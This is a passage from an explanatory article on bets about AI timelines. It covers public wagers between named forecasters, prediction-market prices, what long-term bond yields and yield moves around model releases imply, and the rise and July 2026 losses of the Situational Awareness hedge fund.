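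People also argued about the terms. When the British government announced a £900 million supercomputer in 2023, one reader thought it would meet the $1 billion milestone. Barnett replied that the terms counted the cost of a single training run, not of the machine. He began to think about paying early, partly because he dreaded years of people declaring victory. Another reader was willing to bet on 2030 if a deliberate slowdown by the major AI companies would cancel the bet. Someone asked whether the months OpenAI spent testing GPT-4 after finishing it in August 2022 would count as a slowdown, and the reader who had proposed the clause couldn't decide.

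Another reader told Barnett that, having lost, he ought to accept that AGI would come between 2025 and 2029, but Barnett did not think this followed. His median date for AI that does very well in college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, but his median for AI that radically transforms human life was still 2047, down from about 2070. In *Updating my AI timelines*, he explains that his dates allow for coordinated delays, unrelated catastrophes and a 15% chance that he is fundamentally wrong. Without those allowances, he would have weakly bet on transformative AI before 2039. He can reasonably hold both dates, but then the bet was a poor test of his disagreement with the original post, because he learned much less from losing than he would have from winning, which would have been strong evidence for long timelines.

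### Besiroglu's bet with Daniel Litt

*Will AI be capable of producing an Annals-quality math paper for $100k* (Besiroglu, 2025) describes a bet that Besiroglu had made by March 2025 with Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto. Besiroglu wins if, in March 2030, AI can write number theory papers as good as those the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, was publishing in 2025. The AI has to do this without detailed mathematical guidance and with at most $100,000 of computing per paper.

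Litt gave Besiroglu 3:1 odds, which made sense for Litt only if he was more than 75% sure that AI would fail. Less than a year later, Litt expected to lose, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026). In April 2026, Manifold's traders gave Besiroglu a 63% chance of winning.

Besiroglu and Litt avoided long criteria by making Litt the judge, even though he would be the one to pay. This works only because Besiroglu trusts him, and Litt's public admission suggests that this trust was justified. The standard is still open to argument because Litt describes it as the best few papers of 2025, which is higher than a typical *Annals* paper. The writing could also matter more than the mathematics. According to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), AI agents had settled more than a dozen open mathematical questions by August, but several people doubted that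 the agents could explain their results well enough to write the papers themselves.

### Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and well-known critic of generative AI, made a broader bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. They published the terms in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* If AI can do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice.

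Brundage therefore needs about a 91% chance of winning to break even, while Marcus needs only 9%. Both men warned readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from the odds, which are good enough that almost anyone with doubts about AI would take his side.

The stakes are smaller than the sums pledged, because both men also promised to donate their full amounts whoever wins. The winner only chooses where the money goes. If Brundage thinks Marcus's charity does 80% as much good as his own, losing will cost him the equivalent of $4,000.

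A panel of judges will decide whether each task was technically feasible at modest cost, for example with $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work. They can count a task that nobody has attempted, because companies may not bother to try. Some tailoring to individual tasks is allowed, but not ten completely separate systems. Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks such as cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen.

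Two of the tasks are to follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and to read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text. Taylor, in *2025 in AI predictions*, thought that by the end of 2025 AI could perhaps do the novel task, but could not do four of the ten tasks. Marcus had predicted that no single system would do more than four by then.

Another task is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it. AI has improved at this, but its results are still uneven. In May 2026, Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* after several months and about 112,000 steps, and in June Anthropic's Fable model finished *Pokémon FireRed* in about 50 hours. However, agents with software built specially for the card game *Slay the Spire* won six of ten games at the easiest level and none of 21 at a harder one. In July,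 Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that AI struggled to learn from experience in a complex board game. Epoch AI also found that strategic advice from an experienced player helped the agents only modestly.

Three tasks are ordinary professional work that must be nearly perfect. AI has to write biographies and obituaries of *New York Times* quality without obvious invented facts, legal briefs that cite no invented cases, and more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description. The difficulty depends on how many attempts the judges examine. A model that gets 99% of its briefs right would have only a 37% chance of getting 100 in a row right.

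The mathematical task is to translate proofs into a form that a computer can check. After Litt objected to the first version, Marcus and Brundage narrowed it to 20 papers that rely on results already in formal libraries, and AI has to translate all 20 correctly. The task looks achievable because computers have checked many of AI's own recent proofs, though translating other people's papers is a different task.

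AI also has to make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, writes that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics. Formally validating the solution could take several years, while the judges of this bet may take only some months after the end of 2027 to reach a decision. They would also have to decide whether a proof counts as a paradigm-shifting scientific discovery.

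The last two tasks are to write Pulitzer-calibre books and Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help. In August 2026, *Hurtling through 2026* still called AI agents' writing poor. If AI can do neither task, Brundage needs it to do all the other eight. Even if each of those independently had a 90% chance of success, he would have only a 43% chance of winning. His chance would be higher in practice because the tasks would tend to succeed or fail together, but he needed a 91% chance for the bet to be worth taking.

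Marcus is therefore the favourite, as he was in January 2025, when 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him an 83% chance of winning. During 2025, Brundage still expected AI to be clearly superhuman in most respects by the end of 2027. A win for Marcus would be weak evidence about when AI will transform the economy. Very few people could write a Pulitzer-winning book or make a Nobel-winning discovery, so AI could replace most office workers and still fail at three of these tasks.

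Marcus has also tried to bet much larger sums. In *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, Wadhwa and Marcus (2022) offered to bet Musk $500,000 that his claims about AGI were wrong. After Musk forecast superhuman AI by the end of 2025, an investor offered to raise Marcus's new bet to $10 million, according to Marcus's *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*. Musk doesn't appear to have accepted either offer.

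The bets people make tend to be small enough that reputation matters more than money. If Helm-Burger had waited until 2030 to win, he would have earned $500 on $1,500, or about 3.8% a year. He said the sum would hardly affect his life and that he wanted to show he took his beliefs seriously. Barnett, who took the other side of the bet, worried that losing would ruin his credibility. He and Besiroglu had also offered to split the long bet into a series of two-year contracts, because a payment years away gives people little reason to bet carefully. In *A bet for Samo Burja*, a former machine-learning engineer offered $1,000 against $100 that AGI would arrive within five years. He could not afford more because he had given up a well-paid job to work on AI safety, a move he regarded as his real bet.

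### Kurzweil and Kapor's Turing test

Ray Kurzweil's bet with Mitch Kapor has lasted much longer. Under the terms in Long Bets' *Bet 1* (2002), the $20,000 stake will go to the Kurzweil Foundation if a computer passes the Turing test by the end of 2029, and otherwise to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. Long Bets is a public register of predictions owned by the Long Now Foundation, a non-profit that encourages long-term thinking.

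*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules. Three judges each spend two hours chatting by text with each of four candidates, one computer and three people, for a total of 24 hours of interviews. The computer has to convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank has to equal or beat that of at least two of the three people. No judge or human candidate may have had their intelligence enhanced by a machine, and the rules count using an external computer as enhancement.

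The ranking makes the test harder than it sounds. If a computer seemed so human that the judges ranked all four candidates at random, it would still fail the ranking in about 44% of trials, because it has to do at least as well as two of the three real people. A session includes at least three trials, but the rules don't specify how many the computer has to pass. In a three-trial session, this computer would have a 92% chance of passing the ranking if one trial were enough, and an 18% chance if it had to pass all three. A committee will settle such details, with one member for each bettor and a third whom those two choose.

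Kurzweil's bet is still open, and he can call for a test session before the final one in 2029 if he raises the money for it. *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) describes how he rejected the claim that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed a Turing test, and expected a long period of dubious claims.

Kurzweil could lose even though AI has become intelligent enough, because a company that trains its models to be honest has little reason to build one that lies about being human for two hours. A trader on Manifold's *AGI When?* thought this practically guaranteed that Kurzweil would lose on the letter of the rules, unless Kapor conceded. The trader also disagreed that Kapor would be breaking the spirit of the bet if he won only because the AI was obviously too clever to be human, pointing out that Kapor's own argument was about how hard it is for an AI to imitate a person exactly.

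Forecasts of this bet depend partly on how the question is settled. In October 2025, forecasters on *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (Barnett 2020) gave an 85% chance that an AI would pass. In July 2025, traders gave 60% on Manifold's *Will Ray Kurzweil win his 2029 Turing Test bet with Mitchell Kapor?*, which pays only if the Long Now Foundation announces that he has won. The two groups are different, so the rules may not explain the whole gap, but anyone who doubts that the test will happen properly should give the second question a lower probability.

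Long Bets also has to last until 2029. *Long Bets as Charitable Giving Opportunity* argues that the foundation should wind it down, partly because its website was practically unusable for several years. If it closed, Kurzweil and Kapor could still settle the bet between themselves, but nobody would be obliged to run the test or replace a committee member who died.

### What prediction markets charge for AGI by 2030

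A prediction market lets people trade contracts that pay a fixed amount if something happens. If a contract that pays $1 costs 60 cents, people usually read the price as a 60% chance.

*AGI When?*, a play-money market on Manifold, depends on a difficult Turing test like Kurzweil and Kapor's. Its expected year was 2032 in December 2025. By March 2026 it was 2031, but a trader noticed that the prices for 2025 to 2029 added up to 62%. Both figures can be right, because the expected year is an average and a few very late dates make it later. If the 62% centred on 2028, the remaining 38% would only have to average about 2036 for the expected year to be 2031. A separate question on whether AGI would arrive before 2029 stood at 42% in September 2025, according to Manifold's *Gary Marcus 2029 AI predications*.

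Even with real money, prices on distant events can be far from what traders believe, because a contract ties up the buyer's money until it pays. Suppose a contract pays $1 in three years if an event happens, everyone thinks the chance is 5%, and savings earn 5% a year. The opposite contract, which pays $1 if the event doesn't happen, is then worth 82 cents today. If the first contract costs 15 cents, the opposite one costs 85 cents, so nobody gains by correcting the price. The price can stay anywhere between about 4 and 18 cents, and a reader who sees 15 cents might think traders believe the chance is 15% when they believe it is 5%. An exchange that pays interest on deposits can reduce this problem.

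For AGI, another effect can push the price down. *No, the EMH does not imply that markets have long AGI timelines* (Jakob, 2023) argues that a bet on short timelines ties up the winner's money until that money has lost its value to them. Suppose a woman thinks AGI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030, and that a dollar would then be worth half as much to her. A contract that pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2030 is worth 30 cents to her. But a dollar in her savings would also lose half its value if AGI arrived, so it is worth 70 cents to her on average. She should therefore pay at most 43 cents (30/70) for the contract, even though she thinks it has a 60% chance of paying.

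Settlement rules can distort prices too. In September 2024, Manifold listed two questions about whether AI would wipe out humanity before 2030, one at 7% and the other at 12%. The one at 12% was due to be cancelled in 2027 with no winner, so its traders had even less reason than usual to price it accurately.

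## What long-term interest rates say about AI timelines

Markets in AGI contracts are small, and many use play money. The market for US government bonds is one of the largest in the world, and its prices should also depend on what investors expect from AI. Someone who buys a 30-year bond gives up money now for money in the 2050s. If she expects to be dead by then, or too rich to need the money, she will want a much higher interest rate before she lends.

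In January 2023, the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish used this idea to work out what investors believed about AI timelines. They looked at the real interest rate, which is the interest rate minus expected inflation. At a real rate of 2%, a lender can buy 2% more with her money after each year. Several governments sell bonds whose payments rise with consumer prices (the American ones are called TIPS), so investors can see long-term real rates directly.

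The argument works whether people expect AI to turn out well or badly. People who expect AI to make them rich would rather spend now, while they are still comparatively poor, so they save less and borrow more. People who expect AI to kill everyone have little reason to save. In both cases fewer people want to lend, so borrowers have to offer higher interest rates. End-of-the-world bets follow the same reasoning, but this argument applies it to the savings of a whole economy.

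### The formula and the two readings

Economists usually write the relationship like this:

real rate = impatience + yearly risk of extinction + (aversion to uneven consumption × growth)

Impatience is how much less people value something just because it comes a year later. Aversion to uneven consumption is how fast an extra dollar loses value as a person gets richer. If it equals 1, someone with ten times the income gets a tenth of the benefit from an extra dollar, as in the first section's examples. Growth means growth in consumption.

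The formula gives a real interest rate of 3% when impatience is 1%, the risk of extinction is zero, growth is 2% and aversion is 1. Chow and his co-authors count AI as transformative if it raises world growth above 30% a year, which would double the economy in under three years. Growth of 30% would raise the real rate to 31%. So would a 28% yearly risk of extinction with growth still at 2%.

Real rates had never gone above 5% in the data collected, and in 2022 they were much lower. The American 30-year real rate was below zero in March and ended the year at 1.6%. In autumn 2021, the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at −2.4%. At that rate, lenders get back about 30% of the purchasing power they lent.

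Chow and colleagues saw two possible explanations. Either bond investors are right and transformative AI is probably decades away, or they are wrong and anyone who knows better can profit by borrowing cheaply now or betting that rates will rise. The researchers estimated that such a mistake would leave at least $1 trillion of profit available in US government bonds alone. They leaned towards the first explanation because markets are usually good at collecting information, and they thought investors were decisively rejecting the idea that transformative AI would arrive within ten years. They also advised readers to treat the argument as one model among several.

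### Whether rates really follow growth

The paper tests the formula against historical data. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates on inflation-linked bonds were followed by faster economic growth over the next 10 to 20 years. Ordinary interest rates and growth in 39 rich countries since 1954 showed a similar pattern.

This evidence is thinner than it looks. The oldest inflation-linked series starts in 1985, so there are only a few separate 20-year periods, and growth in the four countries tends to rise and fall together. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) therefore added professional forecasts of inflation from 89 countries. It found that real rates rose when forecasters expected more growth or when a burst of valuable patents gave them reason to.

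Other economists have found a weak or negative relationship between growth and real rates. Chow and colleagues blame poor estimates of expected inflation, which earlier researchers had to subtract from ordinary interest rates. The time span also matters, because over a year or two, high rates cause low growth by making it expensive to borrow and invest. Expected growth should drive the rate only over longer periods.

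Nobody can test how interest rates respond to the risk of extinction, so the evidence comes from studies of people who learned something about their own life expectancy. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. People who found out early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to about 60, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner. But the people in them faced only their own deaths, not everyone's, and a few people saving less doesn't change a country's interest rate.

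The reasoning also holds only if the disaster would leave no survivors. If people expect a catastrophe they might live through, they may save more to get through it, and rates could fall.

### Why a 50% chance adds so little

If everyone knew that growth would jump to 30% in four years and stay there, the real interest rate would be 3% for four years and 31% for the next 26. A 30-year bond would then need a real yield of about 27% a year. No real yield has ever been close to that, so investors aren't certain that such a jump is coming.

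If investors give the jump a 50% chance, the yield is about 5.3%, well below the 15% midpoint between 3% and 27%. This is because investors average the bond's price over the possible outcomes, and the yield follows from that average price. A promise of $100 in 30 years is worth about $41 today if growth stays at 2%, and about 3 cents if growth jumps. The average is roughly $20, which grows to $100 over 30 years at about 5.3% a year.

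| Chance that 30% growth starts in four years | Real yield on a 10-year bond | Real yield on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.8% | 3.35% |
| 50% | 8.2% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 16.2% | 10.7% |
| 100% | 19.8% | 27.3% |

A 50% chance of faster growth can't lower the bond's price by more than half, however fast the growth is, and halving the price of a 30-year bond adds only 2.3 points to its yield. A 50% chance of extinction has almost the same effect, because $100 is worth nothing to a lender who has died. Yields on shorter bonds are more sensitive to short timelines. A 10% chance adds nearly a point to the 10-year yield but only about a third of a point to the 30-year yield, because the same loss is spread over three times as many years.

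A change of a third of a percentage point is hard to notice. The American 30-year real rate rose by more than four times that amount between March and December 2022, and AI can't have had much to do with it, since ChatGPT came out only on 30 November. The formula's estimate of the rate without AI is also uncertain. With an aversion of 2, which is as reasonable as 1, it is 5%. The actual rate at the end of 2022 was lower than the estimate for either value, so the formula's estimates were too high even without AI.

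Rates rose after 2022. Long-term US government bonds yielded an average of about 4.25% in 2023 and 2024, before subtracting inflation. If investors expected inflation slightly above 2%, the real rate was around 2%, still below the 3% in the first row of the table. In the Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations had not shown up in interest rates.

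Low rates are evidence against some forecasts. The forecaster from the first section gives transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving in each of the first four years and 3% in each later year. If all investors shared her view, and AI's arrival would make money worthless because everyone was dead or everything was free, the 30-year real yield would be about 7%. Investors as a group clearly don't share her view. But if they gave transformative AI a 10% chance of arriving within four years and thought little would change otherwise, bond yields would be almost the same as if they gave it no chance. The claim that markets decisively reject transformative AI within ten years is therefore too strong, unless it means only that investors don't think it is likely.

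### What happened to yields when new models came out

Because many things affect the level of interest rates, the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied how rates change when news about AI arrives. Investors learn how fast AI is improving when a leading company releases a new model, and few other things that move government bonds should systematically happen on release days.

The September 2025 version of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) used 15 model releases from 2023 and 2024 by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek. For each release, it compared bond yields 15 trading days before with yields 15 trading days after, a span of about six weeks. The window began before the release because some outsiders get to try models early. The study then took the median change.

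Bond yields fell after good news about AI. The median drop was more than a tenth of a percentage point for most of the government bonds studied, and yields on inflation-protected Treasuries (TIPS) and company bonds also fell. If investors had expected AI to bring either rapid growth or extinction, yields should have risen.

Yields move every day for many reasons, so the calculation was repeated on 5,000 sets of random dates to see how often a fall like this would happen by chance. Random dates gave a result as extreme as the real one about 4% of the time for 30-year government bonds, 15% for 10-year bonds, and 23% for one-year bonds. Long-term bonds reacted most, as one would expect if the news was about the distant future.

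Yield movements around AI releases were no larger than at other times, which doesn't fit this explanation well. Andrews and Farboodi had expected unusually large movements in both directions, as some models impressed investors and others disappointed them. They found instead that the movements went the same way more often than chance would suggest. If investors had learned something important about the next 30 years from the releases, some of the movements should have been large.

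In July 2026, Andrews and Farboodi published a version with twice as many releases. It covered 30 release dates between November 2022 and December 2025, from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. More than half were in 2025, some only days apart, so Andrews and Farboodi used a regression to separate the effects of releases whose windows overlapped. Average yields again fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks after a release.

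They also made the tests stricter. They drew the random dates from the same calendar years as the real ones, because releases had become more frequent, and corrected for testing many bonds at once. They added a second test that keeps the release dates fixed and shifts the whole history of yields forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days, to allow for the possibility that one company's release prompts another's.

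| Trading days on each side of a release | How often random dates do as well | How often shifted yields do as well |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 3.9% | 8.0% |
| 30 | 13.2% | 15.0% |

Only one of the four results is significant at the usual 5% level. The fall is reasonably well established over the shorter window but doubtful over the longer one.

A further result makes coincidence less likely. Yields fell clearly around the 17 releases where the Metaculus median date for the first general AI system moved earlier at about the same time. Over the shorter window, random dates matched that fall only 0.7% of the time after the correction. Yields showed no significant change around the other 13 releases, where the median moved later.

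Metaculus is only a rough guide to what bond investors had learned, and yields oddly didn't rise when AGI seemed to move further away. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that even the disappointing releases were mildly good news. On another Metaculus question, the probability of human-level AI before 2040 rose by an average of 0.5 points around the disappointing releases and 1.3 points around the others.

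The results don't depend on a single episode. GPT-4 and the first Claude model came out on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, and a banking panic could easily lower the yields on government bonds. But with any one, two or three releases left out, yields still fell around the remaining releases that brought AGI closer, although with some combinations the fall was no longer statistically significant. *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates*, by the large bond investor PIMCO, uses a simpler calculation and estimates that yields would have risen by two percentage points over the period it covers without the days when AI models came out.

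### What the fall in yields might mean

According to the formula, yields fall when investors expect less growth or less risk of extinction. In July 2025, Andrews and Farboodi concluded in *Pricing Transformative AI*, the first version of their paper, that each release had led investors to expect less growth, less risk of extinction, or both.

Extinction ("doom") and unlimited wealth ("bliss") would both make money useless, so bond prices can't be used to distinguish between them. An estimate published in September therefore combined the two. Judging by bond prices, the average AI model release lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of doom or bliss by about 0.2 percentage points, or lowered the growth they expected by a comparable amount. Under the first interpretation, fifteen such releases would lower the estimated yearly chance by about three points.

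But investors can lower the yearly chance of doom or bliss by three points only if they started with at least 3%. A 3% chance would by itself have added three points to real rates, and the 30-year real rate was only 1.6% at the end of 2022. The 2026 version finds a smaller effect per release, but over 30 releases the total is still a drop of 2.9 points in the yearly chance of doom or bliss, or 1.5 points in expected growth. Investors who expected 2% growth when ChatGPT came out would have expected about 0.5% by the end of 2025, after three years of rapid progress in AI. The paper itself calls the estimates surprisingly large.

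They also tested whether doom and bliss could fully explain the movements in bond prices. If money becomes worthless, an ordinary government bond and an inflation-protected one (TIPS) that pay out on the same day both become worthless. A change in the probability of that happening should therefore change both prices in the same proportion. Around AI releases, ordinary bonds rose in price relative to TIPS at maturities of about nine years and longer. The difference was only marginally significant, but it suggests that something else also affected prices, perhaps lower expected inflation.

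By July 2026, Andrews and Farboodi no longer claimed to know whether investors had become more or less hopeful about growth, and listed several ways yields could fall while expected growth rose. But because news about AI moves the prices of bonds that have no direct connection with AI, they concluded that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously.

One possible explanation is that AI makes the US government a safer borrower, since a faster-growing economy brings in more tax. The paper tests this using the price of insurance against a US default. That price should have fallen around AI releases if investors had come to see default as less likely, but it showed no strong pattern.

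Even the more modest conclusion may be too strong. In *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, Björkegren (2026) repeated the exercise with 47 models released between late 2022 and August 2025. Twenty-four were closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, which companies keep on their own computers. The other 23 were open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, which anyone can download and modify.

The yield on 30-year government bonds was 0.13 to 0.18 percentage points lower 15 days after the release of a closed model than 15 days before. For open models, it was 0.11 to 0.15 points higher. When Björkegren pooled all the models, the two effects roughly cancelled out, and the combined effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero.

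This removes the strangest implication of the earlier work, that AI releases had pushed yields down by one or two points in total. But open and closed models use much the same technology, so if investors were reacting to how capable AI had become, yields should move in the same direction for both. Björkegren tested whether the difference came from the models' quality, how far they were behind the best model, or whether a Chinese company had made them, and none of these explained it. He also found no meaningful difference between releases that moved the Metaculus date earlier and those that moved it later, although Andrews and Farboodi's best evidence depends on that distinction.

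He suggests that open models may lead many ordinary firms to borrow and invest in their own AI systems, which would push rates up, while closed models leave most of the profit with a few rich companies. The release dates might also just happen to coincide with other news. Yields rose less reliably after open releases than they fell after closed ones, and in some of his tests the rise was hard to distinguish from the general trend. Andrews and Farboodi report results similar to their main ones after adding Meta and DeepSeek, whose main models were open. A few dozen releases in three years are too few to tell yet which pattern will last.

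### Why faster growth might not raise rates

The formula assumes that a richer person has less use for an extra dollar. Nicholas Decker, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025), objects that growth also brings things nobody could buy before. Televisions, for example, became much better as well as cheaper. If AI leads to treatments that add decades of healthy life, a dollar could be worth more after the boom than before it, and people would save for those treatments.

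This lowers the aversion to uneven consumption in the formula. If new goods kept an extra dollar just as useful as people got richer, the aversion would be zero and the real rate would equal impatience, or 1% in the example, even with 30% growth. If the goods were good enough, the rate could be negative. This is a serious objection to using rates to forecast a boom, though it would have to hold for bond investors in general. It doesn't affect the extinction half of the argument, because a longer life is no use to someone who expects everyone to be dead.

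The formula also uses one growth rate for everybody. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 90% chance that AI will double her income within ten years and a 10% chance that it will take her job and leave her with a tenth of her current income. On average she expects to be 81% richer. But an extra dollar would be worth half as much to her in the good case and ten times as much in the bad one, for an average of 1.45 times its value today. If she discounts the future by 1% a year, she would pay $1.31 now for a safe dollar in ten years, a real interest rate of −2.7% a year. If enough investors think like her, they will accept low interest rates on government debt because they are worried about AI, and an observer who sees those rates will wrongly conclude that they don't expect AI to have much effect.

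PIMCO suggests that this kind of precautionary saving may be why yields fall when new models come out. Andrews and Farboodi found little sign that greater uncertainty explained their results. But their calculation treats the whole economy as a single person, so it can't detect a fear that AI will make other people rich.

The economist Caleb Maresca has modelled what happens when people differ, and reached opposite conclusions in two papers. The first, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), assumes that AI takes over all human work at some uncertain date, and that the wages people used to earn go to whoever controls the AI. In his main version, each household's share of this income depends on how much capital it owns when AI arrives, so a household with 10% more capital gets 10% more AI labour.

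Everyone therefore tries to get ahead by accumulating capital. They can't all succeed, because there is only so much AI labour to divide, so they end up consuming less without improving their relative position. Interest rates rise despite all this saving, because bonds, unlike capital, give their owners no claim on AI labour and have to pay enough extra to make up for it. Using forecasts by Metaculus and Ajeya Cotra, Maresca gets one-year interest rates of 10% to 16%, compared with about 3% when there is no race for AI labour. Meanwhile, the profit from each additional machine falls because people have built so many.

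If this model were right, interest rates would be an even better warning sign than Chow and his co-authors thought, because people would push them up before AI had changed anything. But the model's high rates depend on everyone sharing the forecasters' views, and Maresca acknowledges that most households probably don't. He also assumes that each household's share of the new income depends on how much capital it owns. If governments gave each household one AI worker instead, nobody would have a reason to race to accumulate capital.

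Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes his second paper, in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year and the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero. The extra return investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%. In Andrews and Farboodi's explanation, AI moves wealth towards people who own risky assets. The people whose demand sets the price of safe bonds may get none of those gains, and their wages may become less valuable, so they expect to be poorer even as the economy booms.

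The two papers describe a similar event but get safe rates of 16% and almost zero. The result depends on who ends up owning the AI and which investors buy the bonds, which no one knows in advance. A low real rate could therefore mean that investors expect nothing from AI, or that they expect a great deal from it and are afraid of losing out. A rise in real rates to 6% would not prove that investors had come to believe in short timelines either, because AI companies are borrowing heavily to build data centres, and this could raise rates even if the technology disappointed.

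### Who could correct the price

Rates might also be low because the people who expect transformative AI are too few, or have too little money, to move them. Ordinarily, traders who spot a wrong price can profit from it, and their trades correct it. In this case they would sell bonds short, which means borrowing bonds and selling them, hoping to buy them back later at a lower price.

Suppose 30-year bonds yield 3%, and a trader shorts them because she believes there is a 50% chance that 30% growth will start in four years. If other investors agree with her next year, the yield will rise to about 5.3%, the price will halve, and she will make a large profit while money is still useful to her. If they agree only once AI has transformed the world, her winnings will be worth little or nothing to her, as with other bets on short timelines. Her profit depends mostly on when other investors change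 their minds, which she may know nothing about.

A trader who bets that AI will raise long-term interest rates has to stay solvent until they rise. When the yield on a 30-year bond falls by a tenth of a point, its price rises by about 3%, so a trader who has sold short bonds worth ten times her own money would lose about 30% of it. Yields fell by roughly that much around the average model release in Andrews and Farboodi's study, so she would have taken a loss of that size each time, even though the new models confirmed her view of AI. Four such falls in a row would leave her with nothing. She could reduce this risk by making a smaller bet, but it would have less influence on the price.

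Chow and colleagues answer that prices reflect investors' views in proportion to their wealth, so a rich minority that believed in AI could move rates without convincing anyone else. That is true if the minority is rich enough, but if people with 2% of the money in the bond market sold all their bonds, other investors would probably need only slightly higher yields to buy them. Large funds could move rates more, but their clients may withdraw their money after two or three bad years, and the bet could easily take ten years to pay off.

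Long-term borrowing at a fixed rate avoids much of this difficulty. A charity that borrowed for 30 years at a real rate of 2% and spent the money on AI safety would not need anyone else to change their mind. However, few charities can borrow on the same terms as the US government, and the lender would have the same worries about repayment as in an end-of-the-world bet.

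## Situational Awareness, a hedge fund built on short timelines

In June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner published a 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*, in which he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He was in his early twenties, and OpenAI had fired him in April over an alleged leak, an account he disputed. Read's *A new A.I. influencer is producing some of the most criminal charts* notes that he announced an investment firm the same week. The firm became a hedge fund named after the essay (a hedge fund is a private fund for wealthy clients that can borrow money and bet on falling prices). In two years it made some of the largest gains of any fund, then nearly collapsed within a month.

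### From the essay to the portfolio

Aschenbrenner extrapolated the inputs to AI, much as Benjamin Todd did later. He expected that within a few years AI would improve as much again as it had from GPT-2 to GPT-4, which would turn chatbots into agents that could work on their own. He thought these agents could plausibly do an AI researcher's job by about 2027, and would then speed up their own development.

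Investors can use Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument to work out what companies will have to buy as they try to build AGI. Syz Group, a Swiss bank, points to his forecasts of trillion-dollar computing clusters and explosive growth in electricity demand. AI companies pay for chips, memory, buildings and power before they know how good the next model will be, so their suppliers can make money even if AGI never arrives.

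The fund therefore bought shares in memory makers such as SK Hynix, Kioxia and Sandisk. It also bought shares in CoreWeave and Nebius, which rent out computing power, and in bitcoin miners, whose sites already had large electricity connections. In early 2025 it bought a private stake in Anthropic.

The fund sold short the shares of software and outsourcing companies, on the theory that AI would take their business. Short positions usually give a fund some protection, because they gain when the whole market falls. But as AI World's *The big AI short that broke Situational Awareness* (2026) explains, the fund's short positions and its chip shares were both bets on AI. If investors lost faith in AI, the chip shares would fall and the software shares would rise, and the fund would lose on both.

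### What investors gained and lost

The fund took its first outside money on 1 November 2024, according to regulatory filings reviewed in *situational awareness lp* (kiankyars, 2026). By most accounts, it started with about $225 million from backers including Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe. Aschenbrenner later put the figure at a little over $100 million, and some of the promised money may have arrived after the launch.

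The fund gained 47% after fees in the first half of 2025, according to TBPN Digest's *Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness fund is up 47% in H1, managing $1.5B* (2025), and 193% over the whole year, according to *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent* (2026). The Financial Times, citing a letter to investors, reported a 439% gain for the first half of 2026. The Wall Street Journal had put the gain for the first five months at 270%, which implies that the fund grew by about 46% in June alone.

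The fund then lost 67% in July, as Sen and Saini (2026) reported for Reuters. It lost 65% over the full third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year to September, according to Wall Street Journal figures cited in Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026).

These numbers come from different outlets but are consistent. Notes from the Circus' *Situational Awareness* (2026) reports the fund's own figure of a 1,551% gain from launch to June 2026. The returns for 2025 and early 2026 account for nearly all of that, leaving a gain of 4% or 5% for the last two months of 2024.

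| Value at the end of | $100 invested at launch | $100 invested at the start of 2026 | $100 invested on 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $306 | $100 | |
| June 2026 | $1,651 | $539 | $100 |
| July 2026 | $545 | $178 | $33 |
| September 2026 | $578 | $189 | $35 |

The fund was still up for the year after losing 65% because each $100 invested at the start of the year had grown to $539 before the loss. Its earliest backers still had almost six times their money. But an investor who joined on 1 July needed a 186% gain to break even, and the fund held much more money by then than at the start.

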